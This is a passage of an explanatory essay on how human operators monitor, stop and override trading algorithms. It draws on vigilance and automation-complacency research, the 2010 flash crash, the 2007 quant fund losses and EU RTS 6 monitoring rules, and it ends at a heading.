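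Leave and holidays can make two teams fail together even if they share no equipment. Suppose each team misses 5% of faults on nine days out of ten, but 55% on the tenth, when experienced staff are away. Each still misses 10% on average. If their misses on any given day are independent, the same fault gets past both teams 0.25% of the time on ordinary days and about 30% of the time on bad days, or 3.25% overall. Neither the average miss rate nor a drill held when everyone is at work would reveal this.

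Firms usually know in advance which days their regular monitoring staff will be away. A covering operator can practise with the regular team beforehand and should receive a written guide to what normal alerts look like, whom to call and when to stop trading without asking permission. The firm can also tighten its automatic limits on those days. This would delay some harmless orders, but there are probably fewer of them on a public holiday.

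## Can people who rarely act stay ready to act?

Citigroup's regular monitoring desk was understaffed on the morning of its erroneous orders, and a full team might have done better. But months of uneventful watching poorly prepare even a rested, experienced operator for a few minutes of urgent decisions. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, gave the classic account of why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft.

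Bainbridge's argument begins with a designer who thinks people are unreliable and automates every task he or she can specify. The operator keeps the tasks the designer did not know how to automate, which mostly arise when something has gone wrong. These tasks demand more skill than routine work, but operators gained and kept their skill by doing routine work. By removing the easy part of the job, automation therefore makes the rest harder. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the most spending on training.

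She also worried about what would happen when the first operators retired. They could draw on their experience of running plants by hand, but their successors would have no such experience. Trading firms automated mostly in the 2000s, so many of today's operators have probably never worked a large order themselves.

An operator who has to step in must notice that something is wrong, understand what the system is doing, and have the skill to respond. An operator can do one of these and still fail at another. Knight's senior staff noticed the growing positions soon after the market opened but did not understand them. Citigroup's covering desk did not notice the erroneous orders on its screen.

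### Noticing a rare fault

During the Second World War, British radar operators on long flights over the sea kept missing German submarines, even though they were well trained and had every reason to pay attention. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes his experiment. People watched a pointer move round a plain background in regular steps for two hours, and had to report the occasional double step.

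*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Academies review chapter written with tank crews in mind, reports that accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and more slowly after that. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. In many later experiments, the full decline occurred within 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15.

Researchers still disagree about the cause, which matters because it affects which remedy will work. Suppose readings follow a bell curve, a fault raises their average by two standard deviations, and an operator reacts to anything more than one standard deviation above normal. The first row of the table shows how that operator performs at the start of a watch. The other rows show three changes that each reduce detection to 69%.

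| What changes during the watch | Faulty readings noticed | Normal readings mistaken for faults | What might help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 84% | 16% | |
| Faults become harder to tell from normal readings | 69% | 16% | A clearer signal |
| The operator waits for stronger evidence | 69% | 7% | Feedback and practice with faults |
| The operator isn't looking 18% of the time | 69% | 13% | Breaks, interruptions and sounds |

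*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews about 75 years of experiments on vigilance. Many studies found that the longer people kept watch, the stronger the evidence they needed before reporting a signal, and some recent analyses also found lapses of attention. Evidence that people become worse at telling signals from noise is more disputed. When people make almost no false reports to begin with, the calculations can make greater caution look like a loss of this ability. A trading firm would have the same difficulty with its own records, because an operator who almost never makes a needless stop leaves few false reports to count.

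One explanation for the growing caution is that people begin by expecting too many signals and adjust when few appear. An analysis of 30 published studies supported this. If it is right, an operator who has closed 98 false alarms in a year will be slow to believe the next one because of that experience rather than because of tiredness.

Rarity also makes people miss things when they haven't been watching for long. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for a tool in cluttered images. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. This is probably the more worrying result for a trading desk, because a change of shift can relieve a tired operator but doesn't make faults more common.

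The half-hour decline may not apply directly to a desk with many screens. The National Academies describe experiments in which people watched between 6 and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, although they missed a fair number of signals throughout. Another experiment, with three displays, found a decline from the first signal. Nobody has fully explained the difference, so a firm has no sound basis for telling operators that they are reliable for 30 minutes and unreliable afterwards.

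Bainbridge thought the evidence was already strong enough to stop making people monitor systems continuously. She wanted automatic audible alarms to do it instead, and trading firms have largely taken the same approach. Operators then judge alerts rather than find faults unaided, but this only helps if they take the alerts seriously.

### Trusting a system that is usually right

Automation complacency means checking an automated system less because it has usually been right. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) tested for it in 24 adults using a simple flight simulator. Participants kept a marker on target with a joystick and managed the fuel in several tanks while software monitored four gauges. Sixteen gauge faults occurred every ten minutes, and participants had to catch any that the software missed.

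For a quarter of the participants the software always caught 14 of the 16 faults, and for another quarter it always caught nine. For the rest it alternated between 14 and nine every ten minutes. Participants with alternating software were soon catching more than 80% of the faults it missed. Those with constant software stayed well below that, with no significant difference between the 14-fault and nine-fault groups. Consistent software seems to have made people complacent even when it performed poorly.

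The researchers switched the gauge software off for the last 20 minutes. Participants who had used constant software improved, but they never caught up with the others. This suggests that operators may not become fully alert even once a fault is obvious.

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported similar results with 40 participants. The difference between software with constant reliability and software with changing reliability appeared after about 20 minutes. But when watching the gauges was their only task, participants detected faults very efficiently with either kind of software. Complacency therefore seems to depend on having other tasks, as a trader does when watching an algorithm between client calls.

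An operator with other duties may stop checking the system, but one with no other duties has the dull job in which Mackworth found the vigilance decrement. A sensible compromise is to give the operator other work on the same system, such as investigating the previous day's mismatches or testing limits. No experiment described here tested that arrangement, but it would at least give the operator a reason to look at the system's behaviour.

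Calling reduced checking a failing is also a little unfair. Faults are so much rarer than checks that anyone with other work would check less often, and would usually be right to do so.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a research review, reports that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice does not overcome it. The review also reports that automation bias, the tendency to give too much weight to a machine's advice, affects teams as well as individuals and that instructions do not prevent it.

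Recent writing on AI systems describes the same pattern. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) cites an experiment in which 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Radiologists at every level of experience were significantly less accurate when the suggestions were wrong. They had to judge each case, so their task was closer to approving orders than to monitoring them. An operator on the loop has less reason to examine any one decision and could plausibly do worse.

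### Understanding what the system is doing

An operator who notices a fault still needs to know what the system has been doing. Researchers call this situation awareness, meaning a grasp of what is happening, what it implies and what is likely to happen next. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (Endsley and Kiris, 1995), participants did a navigation task with the help of an expert system, a program that makes decisions from stored rules. The researchers then made the program fail. Participants who understood the situation less well took longer to decide what to do. Those who had kept more control over the decisions lost less of their understanding.

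The researchers thought the most likely cause was the change from working something out to passively receiving the answer. In trading, someone who has bought shares by hand all morning may know that a large seller keeps appearing at $50.10, that one exchange has been slow since ten o'clock, and that the last few orders moved the price more than usual. An operator who has supervised the same purchase can look up the same fills, but would still have to work out what they mean.

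Bainbridge noticed how long it takes to build this kind of understanding. Operators of manually controlled plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator responding to an alert doesn't have that time. The response time assumed earlier for a staffed desk was three and a half minutes, with only two for diagnosis.

The kind of work a firm automates also matters. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, Endsley and Kaber tested 30 people on a simulated control task, dividing the work between person and machine in different ways. People benefited most when the machine carried out the actions, but only while it worked properly. When it failed, they recovered less well because they had not been acting themselves. An execution algorithm divides the work in much the same way, since it sends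 all the child orders itself.

Linda Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*. More automation generally improved performance and reduced workload in normal operation, but left people less aware of the situation and less able to cope with a failure. These disadvantages were greatest when automation selected actions as well as presenting information. A firm that reversed its automation to keep operators alert would therefore lose daily benefits in return for a better response to very rare failures.

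Endsley claims more generally, in *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, that people become less able to take over as automation becomes more reliable. In trading, each improvement in the automatic controls would then make the operator a slightly weaker backup. The improvement can still be worthwhile. If better controls cut faults from one every two years to one every 10, and the operator's chance of responding in time falls from 80% to 50%, uncontained faults fall from one every 10 years to one every 20.

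### Keeping the skill to respond

Skills fade without use. Bainbridge described how experienced plant operators could move a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while inexperienced ones overshot and had to correct themselves. An expert who has only monitored for a long time may perform like a beginner and be unable to tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from their own clumsy correction.

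Unlike a pilot, who can't switch off an aircraft in flight, a trading operator can usually halt a strategy, and doing so takes little skill. Deciding what to do with the positions it leaves behind is harder. Suppose a stopped strategy leaves the firm with 100,000 unwanted shares at $50. Selling them all at once might push the price down by 50 cents on average and cost $50,000. Selling them over two hours would probably move the price less, but the firm could lose $100,000 if the market fell by 2% in the meantime. Judging this well takes practice at trading, which operators get little of because the algorithm normally does the trading.

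Real faults give operators very little practice. If a firm has one fault every two years and three operators split the shifts equally, each will handle one about every six years. If faults occur at random, an operator who stays for three years has about a 61% chance of leaving without ever having handled one.

### How much does a trading desk resemble a laboratory?

Participants in these experiments mostly watched simple displays for an hour or two, with little to lose. Klein and Feltmate acknowledge that much vigilance research seems unrealistic, partly because researchers need tasks they can control and enough false reports to analyse. Signals are also far more frequent in the experiments than faults are on a trading desk. Some of the best-known experiments used about 30 signals an hour, roughly 100,000 times the rate on a desk with one fault in two years of 6.5-hour trading days. Wolfe's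 results suggest that people would be more likely to miss such rare faults, but nobody can simply extrapolate that far.

Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how people work with automation, object more broadly that models of the different levels of automation may not describe how operators behave in complex real systems, where the models' predictions often fail to match observations. Real operators talk to each other, know their equipment and find their own ways to keep track of it. This objection gives good reason to doubt the exact size of the laboratory effects, but less reason to expect operators to be free of them, because the radar crews whose misses prompted Mackworth's work were also trained professionals doing a real job.

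Having money at stake may make people more attentive, but it also makes them reluctant to stop a profitable strategy. The EDPS points out that people may also hold back from overriding a system because they fear the consequences if it later proves to have been right. Either kind of reluctance can make someone act too late, even if they notice every fault.

Colleagues can help by mentioning a strange price or asking why a strategy is still running, which experiments on people working alone don't measure. But automation bias also affects teams, and two people who see nothing unusual on the same screen may reassure each other. Computer security teams are a closer comparison than people watching a pointer on a clock. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* describes analysts who work through large numbers of alerts, most of them false,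 to find a real intrusion. Like an operator's work, theirs is monotonous and its targets are rare.

Christian Borch and Ann-Christina Lange (2017), in *High-frequency trader subjectivity*, used interviews, observation and trading manuals to study people who run very fast algorithms. They found that good traders are expected to have the emotional discipline to leave the algorithms alone. This restraint is usually sensible, because a nervous trader who keeps overriding a sound strategy will lose money. But it also trains traders not to act, and when a fault occurs they have to recognise quickly that the usual rule no longer applies.

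A written stopping rule would also help here, because the trader can follow it without wondering whether the urge to intervene is just nerves. The rule distinguishes a loss within the strategy's normal range, which the trader should wait out, from behaviour the strategy should never show.

In their fieldwork, mentioned earlier, Min and Borch looked more at the organisation than at the individual. They recommend that trading firms borrow practices from high-reliability organisations, such as aircraft carriers and nuclear power stations, which run dangerous systems with few accidents. These organisations investigate small anomalies in case they are early signs of a larger problem, and let the people with the most relevant knowledge make urgent decisions, whatever their rank. On a trading desk, that could mean investigating a ten-share mismatch or letting a junior technician halt a strategy.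 The advice is sensible, but interviews and observation cannot show how many faults it would catch or how much faster people would respond.

### Drills with artificial faults

Practice with faults is the most promising remedy because it can help people notice, understand and respond to them. According to the National Academies, people who first trained with frequent signals later detected more of them, even after the signals became rare. Airport security similarly inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags, which also shows managers how many the screeners find.

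A trading firm could train operators on the same replays it uses to test its limits, in which faults are added to past trading days. Or it could put false readings on the monitoring screens while the real system trades normally. It should not add faults to the trading system itself. Bainbridge warned that operators would stop trusting a machine deliberately made less reliable, and in a live market such a fault could also lose money.

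If nearly all serious alerts are drills, an operator may assume that the next one is too. The firm can avoid this problem by requiring the same response to drills and real alerts, including the stop. If each drill halts one small strategy, at the $5,000 cost assumed earlier, twelve drills a year cost $60,000. If a real fault occurs every two years and a timely stop prevents a $5 million loss, the drills break even when they raise the chance of a timely stop by 2.4 percentage points.

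The faults should vary, and some should have causes the operator has never seen. Bainbridge noted that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training for extreme events has to teach general strategies. She also found it odd to train people to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a response to her work, also argues that people's ability to vary what they do is an asset and that procedures would fail without it. In trading, a useful general strategy is to halt first and diagnose afterwards. That would have helped Knight more than rehearsing its particular software fault.

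### Breaks and rotation

There is good experimental evidence that breaks help people stay attentive. Mackworth found that a half-hour rest, a telephone call or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline in attention, while urging people to concentrate did nothing. Klein and Feltmate describe another experiment in which 30-second interruptions every five minutes greatly reduced the decline. These findings apply mainly to attention, and they don't show that breaks improve diagnosis or prevent complacency.

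When operators rotate, each new one needs time to catch up. If this takes 15 minutes, a desk that changes operators every half-hour spends half its time with someone who is still catching up. Two operators working overlapping one-hour turns would avoid this, because one of them would change every 30 minutes while the other had already been watching for at least that long. This doubles the staff, so it may be worth doing only at the riskiest times, such as the market open or the first hours after a software release.

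The experiments don't support a precise limit on shift length because the timing of the decline varied so much between them. A firm could set its own limit by running drills early and late in a shift and comparing the response times.

### Manual work and active checks

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. Operators may welcome this. At one plant she knew of, managers had to be present at night to stop operators from switching to manual. In the first of their two 1992 experiments, Parasuraman and colleagues alternated ten-minute periods of manual and automatic control and found no lasting loss of performance when people returned to manual. This is encouraging, but ten minutes of automation tests people much less than six months would.

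On a trading desk, an operator could work a small parent order by hand each week. If the order is for 5,000 shares and the operator pays two cents a share more than the algorithm would have, the practice costs $100. This practice should help with reading the order book and selling an unwanted position, but it teaches little about handling a loop that sends 100 orders a second. To prepare for that, the operator would do better to practise cancelling orders through the exchange's separate tool or finding the source of a mismatch without the usual screen.

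Some displays make the operator confirm regularly that someone is watching, for example by pressing a button every ten minutes. This shows only that a person is awake and near the keyboard. Factories used to ask operators to keep a written log for the same purpose, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

A better check is a question that the operator can't answer by copying from the screen, such as which strategy would cause the most trouble if all its open orders filled. Researchers measure situation awareness in a similar way, by freezing a simulation, hiding the displays and asking about the current state. A few such questions a day would probably be enough. Checking also takes effort, and Bainbridge cites a study in which people performed worse with a computer's help because they still made every decision themselves and had to check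 the computer too.

### The case for an idle operator

An operator may seldom act because the system works well. Hard blocks stop erroneous orders and suspensions halt strategies stuck in a loop, which leaves nothing for a person to do. If so, how often operators intervene would be a poor measure of their performance, because a firm could raise the number by building worse controls. Operators who felt they had to justify their jobs might also stop healthy strategies.

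This argument is largely right, but operators would also be idle if they were failing to notice faults. Two firms could each go a year without an intervention, one because it had no faults and the other because its operators missed some small ones that happened to cost little. Their attendance records and lists of closed alerts could look the same.

A firm can use drills to test whether operators who rarely intervene are still ready to. It can measure how many artificial faults they notice and how quickly they stop the right strategy, and check whether they do so without waiting for permission. It can ask them at random moments what the system holds and why. It can also test whether they can sensibly close an unwanted position once automated trading has stopped.

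The small number of drills limits what such tests can prove. At 95% confidence, an operator who passes 12 drills out of 12 could still have a true failure rate as high as 22%. If three operators pass all 36 of their combined drills, the upper limit for the team falls to about 8%. The drills should also be unannounced, and some should fall on holidays and busy mornings, because success in a rehearsed drill at a quiet time is a poor guide to performance on other days.

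Drill results are useful only if the firm compares them with how quickly its own faults develop. If operators are slower in drills than the firm assumed when it set its alerts, and further training doesn't help, it will have to slow the strategy, alert them earlier or add an automatic suspension. Bainbridge likewise argued that failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response, and that if nobody can build one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the process.

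## When operators do intervene, does it help?

An operator who notices a fault in time can still make it worse, as Knight's staff did by repairing a router while it was still trading. Whether an intervention helps depends on its purpose and on what the operator knows.

| Intervention | What the operator needs to know | How it can do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping a malfunction | The system is doing something it should never do | It leaves trades half finished |
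| Reducing risk | How much more the firm can afford to lose, and what selling will cost | The selling moves prices against the firm and against others |
| Overriding a sound strategy | Something relevant that the strategy ignores | A worse judgement replaces a better one |
| Restarting after a halt | The fault has gone, and the firm's records match the exchange's | The fault comes back |

Operators need the least information to stop a malfunction. If a system has bought more shares than its parent order asked for, the operator can stop it without knowing why. A loss is much weaker evidence that something is wrong, because sound strategies often lose money. Suppose a strategy earns 0.05% a day on average, with a standard deviation of 1%. If its daily results are independent and normally distributed, it will lose money in about 41% of 20-day months. A strategy that has stopped working and earns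 nothing on average will lose money in 50% of them. An operator who thought there was a 5% chance that the strategy had stopped working should raise that to only 6% after a losing month, and to about 11% after a losing year.

Operators can easily confuse a malfunction with an ordinary run of losses, since they may press the same button in both cases. Someone who halts a strategy only because it is losing may believe that it has malfunctioned.

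### What a kill function leaves behind

A kill function cancels a firm's open orders but leaves its existing positions in place, and some of the cancelled orders may have been protecting those positions. A stop-loss order, for example, sells a holding once the price falls to a set level, and a kill function that cancels everything cancels it too. When a market maker uses a kill function, its quotes also disappear, so other traders have fewer people to trade with.

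Cancelling orders partway through a hedged trade can leave a firm exposed. Suppose a firm wants to buy 100,000 shares of company A and sell short 100,000 shares of a similar company, B, both at $50. With both positions in place, if the market falls by 2%, the firm loses about $100,000 on A and gains about $100,000 on B. But suppose an alarm goes off when the algorithm has bought all the A shares and sold none of the B shares, and the operator cancels all open orders. The firm now owns $5 million of A with no hedge.

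The next table compares three ways to handle those shares, assuming that selling them all at once costs 25 cents a share and selling them over an hour costs 5 cents. Hedging with stock index futures, which rise and fall with the market, costs $1,000 in total.

| What the firm does after cancelling its orders | Result if the market is flat | Result if the market falls 2% in the first hour |
|---|---|---|
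| Investigates for an hour, then sells A over the next hour | −$5,000 | −$105,000 |
| Sells all of A immediately | −$25,000 | −$25,000 |
| Sells index futures immediately, then closes both positions over an hour | −$6,000 | −$6,000 |

The orderly exit with futures is cheap in both markets, although the firm can still lose money if A falls by more than the market does. Selling everything at once is expensive but certain. Keeping the shares while investigating could make a profit if the market rose, but the firm would be making an unplanned $5 million bet.

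The operator should still cancel first if the algorithm is buying in a loop. A minute's delay costs as much as the 2% fall, at the $100,000 a minute assumed earlier for a serious fault. An orderly exit can begin once the faulty orders have stopped, and it needs a working route to the market that doesn't depend on the faulty algorithm. The switches FIA describes, which allow only orders that reduce risk, might have let the algorithm finish selling B. That would be safe only if the fault did not also affect the sale, and an operator may not know whether it does when the alarm goes off.

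### Pausing on 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by 5–6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly, in what is now called the flash crash. The US futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated it with the SEC. Their report, *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, describes an automatic halt to all trading in one market and separate decisions by many firms about whether to keep trading.

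At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund group started an algorithm to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index, to hedge shares it already owned. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. The group set the algorithm to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, and the sale took 20 minutes. The same group had once taken more than five hours to sell that many contracts, partly by hand and partly with algorithms that considered price and time.

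An algorithm with a target based on volume can sell more even when there are no new buyers. If fast traders pass 10,000 contracts among themselves in a minute, the algorithm sells another 900 in the next. Something similar happened that afternoon, when high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Prices had already fallen about 3% in four minutes, and they now fell another 1.7%.

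At 2:45:28 p.m., the Chicago Mercantile Exchange automatically paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. During the pause, traders could enter, change and cancel orders but could not trade, according to the Institute for Financial Markets (2011). CME Group, which owns the exchange, told Congress that the price rose from about 1,056 to 1,097 in the three minutes after trading resumed.

One episode cannot prove that the pause caused the recovery. But the big seller still had about 40,000 contracts to sell when the pause began, so prices recovered while its algorithm was selling. This makes it less likely that they rose just because the selling had ended. The trade magazine FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reported that an official advisory committee thought the pause had worked well, but that five seconds could be too short after major news.

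The pause mainly gave buyers time to enter orders before more sales took place. Someone at the mutual fund group could have paused the selling algorithm for longer, but that would have left part of the group's share portfolio unhedged in a falling market. An order that took price into account would have been a better precaution, because it could have slowed the selling without anyone having to make that choice.

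### When every firm pauses separately

The pause in futures did not end the trouble in individual shares. Many firms that normally provided quotes had set their systems to stop if prices moved too far, so that traders and risk managers could assess the market. The systems stopped as intended, and people then had to decide whether to resume trading.

The firms had good reasons to hesitate. According to the CFTC and SEC, they worried that their price data might be wrong, that they were close to their risk limits, or that their systems could not handle so many orders. Some feared that a catastrophe had occurred and they had not yet heard about it. Others thought an exchange might later cancel some of their trades. If it cancelled a firm's purchase of one security but not the offsetting sale of another, the firm would be left with an unhedged position long after the operator thought the trade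 was complete.

Some firms resumed with wider gaps between their buying and selling prices, and many withdrew completely. A few went back to trading by hand, but volume had risen almost tenfold, so they could follow only some of their usual shares. Manual trading worked poorly as a backup here, although it may still work for a firm that needs to close a few positions.

With fewer firms quoting, some orders to buy or sell at any available price were filled at stub quotes, which market makers post far from the real price to meet a duty to quote continuously. A few shares traded at a penny and others at $100,000. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from earlier prices, and the exchanges later cancelled them. But more than 98% of the shares traded in those 20 minutes changed hands within 10% of their earlier price.

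A firm that stopped quoting because it distrusted its data was probably right. It lowered its own risk and left everyone else with a slightly thinner market. When many firms did this at once, some shares had almost no buyers. An exchange's halt avoids this problem within its own market because sales stop when quotes do. A firm's kill function removes only that firm, while the rest of the market keeps trading. A market-wide stop on AI agents would have the same problem if other traders could carry on.

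### Deciding to restart

Each firm that paused in 2010 also had some reason to let others return first, because the first market maker back could expect to buy from everyone who was waiting to sell. Buyers and sellers returned as they finished checking their data and systems, and most prices were normal again by about 3:00 p.m.

A firm should require more evidence to restart after an internal fault than it did to stop, because it needs reason to think the cause is gone. It also needs to know what it owns, which orders are still open and whether its price data is current. A suspended algorithm will look quiet even if the fault remains, so its quietness is not evidence of a repair.

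The stopping rule works in reverse for restarting. Suppose another hour of waiting costs $10,000 in lost trading and a repeat of the fault would cost $1 million. Restarting pays on average only if the chance that the fault remains is below 10,000 / 1,010,000, or about 1%. At a 5% chance, a full restart would lose about $50,000 on average, far more than the $10,000 cost of waiting. A trial at one-twentieth of the normal size would cut that loss to $2,500 and might show whether the repair had worked, though it would miss a fault that appears only when the system is busy.

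Even an algorithm that works correctly can cause trouble when it restarts. Suppose one is buying 500,000 shares evenly over an eight-and-a-half-hour session. If the operator suspends it for two hours, it falls about 118,000 shares behind. An algorithm that keeps to its original schedule may try to buy all of those shares as soon as it restarts. Before restarting it, the operator should set a new schedule or ask whoever ordered the shares whether the firm still wants all of them.

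### Cutting losses in August 2007

An operator's decision to reduce risk is harder to judge than a decision to stop a fault, because the strategy may be working as designed. In August 2007, several hedge funds that traded shares with mathematical models lost unusually large amounts over three days, then recovered part of the money on the fourth. They held some shares and sold others short, so a general rise or fall in the market should have had little effect on them. Newspapers reported losses of between 5% and 30% for the month.

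Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo, both then at MIT, simulated a simple strategy of this kind, which bought the previous day's worst-performing shares and sold short the best. It lost money in the same week. In *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (2007), they suggest that one or more large funds had to sell their positions quickly, perhaps to meet losses on mortgage investments. These sales pushed prices against other funds with similar positions, which then cut those positions to limit their losses and pushed prices further.

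Cutting positions could be sensible for one firm and harmful to the rest. For example, a hypothetical fund has $100 million of its own money and $800 million of positions, counting both shares held and shares sold short. If prices move 2.5% against it, it loses $20 million. To bring its positions back to eight times its remaining $80 million, it has to cut them to $640 million.

Closing $160 million of positions saves the fund $4 million if prices move another 2.5% against it. But if the closing itself moves prices by 0.25%, that costs the fund about $1.8 million, mostly on the positions it still has. If four other funds each hold the same $800 million of positions, each loses $2 million, or $8 million in total. They may then have to cut their positions as well.

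If prices instead recover by 2.5%, the fund gets back $16 million, while one that did not cut its positions gets back $20 million. Khandani and Lo think that funds that had reduced their positions similarly missed part of the recovery on 10 August. Selling may still have been right, because a fund with positions eight times its own money would lose all of it if prices moved 12.5% against it, and nobody could be sure on 9 August that the losses would end the next day. A fund that could have survived further losses had a weaker reason to sell.

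Khandani and Lo call their explanation tentative because they had no access to the funds' own records. Their simulation also cannot distinguish sales a manager ordered from sales that followed a loss limit set in advance. In a follow-up using transaction data, Khandani and Lo (2011) dated the main wave of selling to between the market open and 1 p.m. on 6 August. They also found signs that market makers temporarily withdrew money starting on 8 August, so funds that sold later may have faced a thinner market.

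This explanation also shows how little a fund can learn about the market from its own telemetry. A manager could know every position the fund held and still not know how many competitors held the same ones. With hindsight, smaller positions beforehand would have protected the fund better than a fast exit, because it could have waited longer before it had to sell.

### Do people improve on an algorithm's decisions?

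Good public evidence on traders who override sound strategies is scarce, but companies that forecast sales have better records of overrides. *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006) uses about 66,000 forecasts from three manufacturers and a retailer. In each company, software forecast a product's sales and staff could then change the forecast, often because they knew about something like a planned promotion. The researchers compared both versions with actual sales.

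| Forecasts that staff changed | Average error before | Average error after | Changes in the wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, raised | 29.1% | 39.6% | 34.4% |
| Manufacturers, lowered | 46.9% | 26.6% | 28.3% |
| Retailer, raised | 32.1% | 64.9% | 50.6% |
| Retailer, lowered | 40.9% | 28.5% | 20.5% |

Staff made the forecasts considerably more accurate when they lowered them, but less accurate when they raised them. At the retailer, staff were no better than chance at judging whether a forecast was too low. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) attribute the difference to optimism.

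When the manufacturers raised their forecasts, the median error fell from 20.2% to 17.6%, so a typical change may have helped a little, but a minority of very large mistakes pushed up the average error. A trader with the same record would remember being right more often than not but would still lose money.

Large changes were more often in the right direction than small ones. When the manufacturers' staff raised a forecast by more than the median amount, they were right about the direction 74% of the time, compared with 55% for smaller increases. The researchers assume that people make large changes when they have reliable information, and recommend leaving the forecast alone without such information. Fildes and Goodwin (2007) likewise concluded in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* that staff at four companies made too many changes.

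People find this advice hard to follow. Fildes and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which participants kept adjusting forecasts even though a display showed them that this reduced accuracy and cost them money. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts, including some wrong ones, became less willing to bet on it, even when they had also seen it do better than a person. In later experiments, they found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could change its forecasts slightly.

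A trading operator sees every loss the algorithm makes but not the losses the operator's own decisions would have made instead, which could easily lead to the same unfair comparison. The sales evidence applies only in part, because a forecaster had weeks to consider a promotion while an operator may have minutes, and because changing a sales forecast doesn't move a market price. The finding about direction is also hard to apply to trading. The closest equivalent of an optimistic change may be keeping a position that the model would sell, but none of these studies tested that.

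### Never override, or use judgement?

Some trading firms make it a rule never to override the model, and they have good arguments for it. Operators doubt the model most after a loss, even though they have usually learned little about whether the strategy still works. An operator who switches it off after losses and back on after gains can easily sell low and buy high. After an override, the firm's results also no longer show how the model would have done alone.

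The argument for judgement is that operators may have relevant information that the model lacks. If a company announces at noon that its accounts are false, a strategy based on past prices may buy more of its shares because the price has fallen, but an operator can read the announcement and step in. The two positions are each right about a different kind of override. Operators have good reason to intervene when they know a specific fact that the strategy ignores, but usually not when they are just uncomfortable with its recent losses.

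A rule against ever overriding the system is therefore too strict, but it is a better default than letting operators act on any doubt. The rule should apply only to trading decisions, so that operators can still stop a malfunctioning system.

Firms try to combine the two by agreeing on written triggers before anything goes wrong. For example, if a strategy loses more than 4% of its capital in a week, the operator might have to halve its positions over the next two days. The firm can work out in advance what selling would cost. The instructions should also specify who can restore the positions and on what evidence, or a temporary reduction may last for months because nobody wants to be responsible for ending it.

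Written triggers can fail as the funds did in 2007. If many firms sell after a 4% loss, the first sales may push the others past that limit. A firm can reduce this danger by cutting positions in stages and allowing for other firms' sales when it sets its trigger, but it can't remove the danger because it doesn't know its competitors' limits.

No list of triggers will cover every event, so operators need some freedom to act on something new. A reasonable compromise is to let them reduce a position immediately but require a second person's approval to increase one. They would have to write down what the strategy had missed, and the override would expire at the end of the day unless somebody renewed it.

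The firm can then keep running the original model on paper and compare its results with the operator's. It should do this for every override, including those already judged to be good decisions. Even so, it will learn slowly. Seven helpful overrides out of an operator's first ten would be weak evidence of skill, because someone choosing at random would do at least as well about 17% of the time.

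## What does the law demand of the people on watch, and who answers for a failure?

Firms can write their own rules for overriding a model, but the law sets minimum requirements for watching and stopping it. In the EU and the UK, most of these come from a 2017 European regulation known to practitioners as RTS 6 (regulatory technical standard 6), which the UK kept after leaving the EU. RTS 6 requires firms to have particular people on watch and to send them alerts within a fixed time, but it sets no deadline for their response. In the best-known failures, regulators have fined the firm and taken no action against the people on watch.

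### Five seconds for the alert

Article 16 of RTS 6 requires both the trader and an independent risk function to monitor an algorithm in real time. They must also monitor any orders that clients send under the firm's trading code. The independent monitor may work for an outside company.

The European Commission also requires firms to ensure that regulators, exchanges and clearing firms (which guarantee completed trades) can reach the staff on watch at all times. Firms have to test their contact procedures periodically, including those for outside trading hours, so that people with enough authority can reach each other in an emergency. This requirement is useful because communication can fail, as it did at Citigroup, where an email between two monitoring teams went unanswered for hours.

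Alerts must appear within five seconds of the event. The firm must then act "as soon as possible", if necessary by withdrawing from the market in an orderly way, and its staff must respond "in a timely manner", but the rules set no specific time limit for either.

Leaving the number out makes sense because one minute would be far too long for a loop that sends 100 orders a second and needlessly short for a strategy that drifts over several weeks. A deadline might also push operators to stop healthy systems before checking them. But without a number, a firm may learn what "timely" meant only after an accident, from a regulator who already knows the outcome. I think it would be better to make each firm calculate how long its own faults can run before they breach a limit, and then show in drills that its staff can respond within that time.

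ESMA expects firms to have written procedures for what staff should do after a limit has repeatedly blocked orders or a suspension has taken effect, with a response proportionate to the possible disruption. Depending on the alert, staff might halt one algorithm's trading in one share, all its trading for one client, or the whole algorithm. Such procedures would have helped Citigroup's covering desk. However, ESMA's briefing is not binding, and national regulators do not have to explain why they depart from it.

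### The duty to be able to stop

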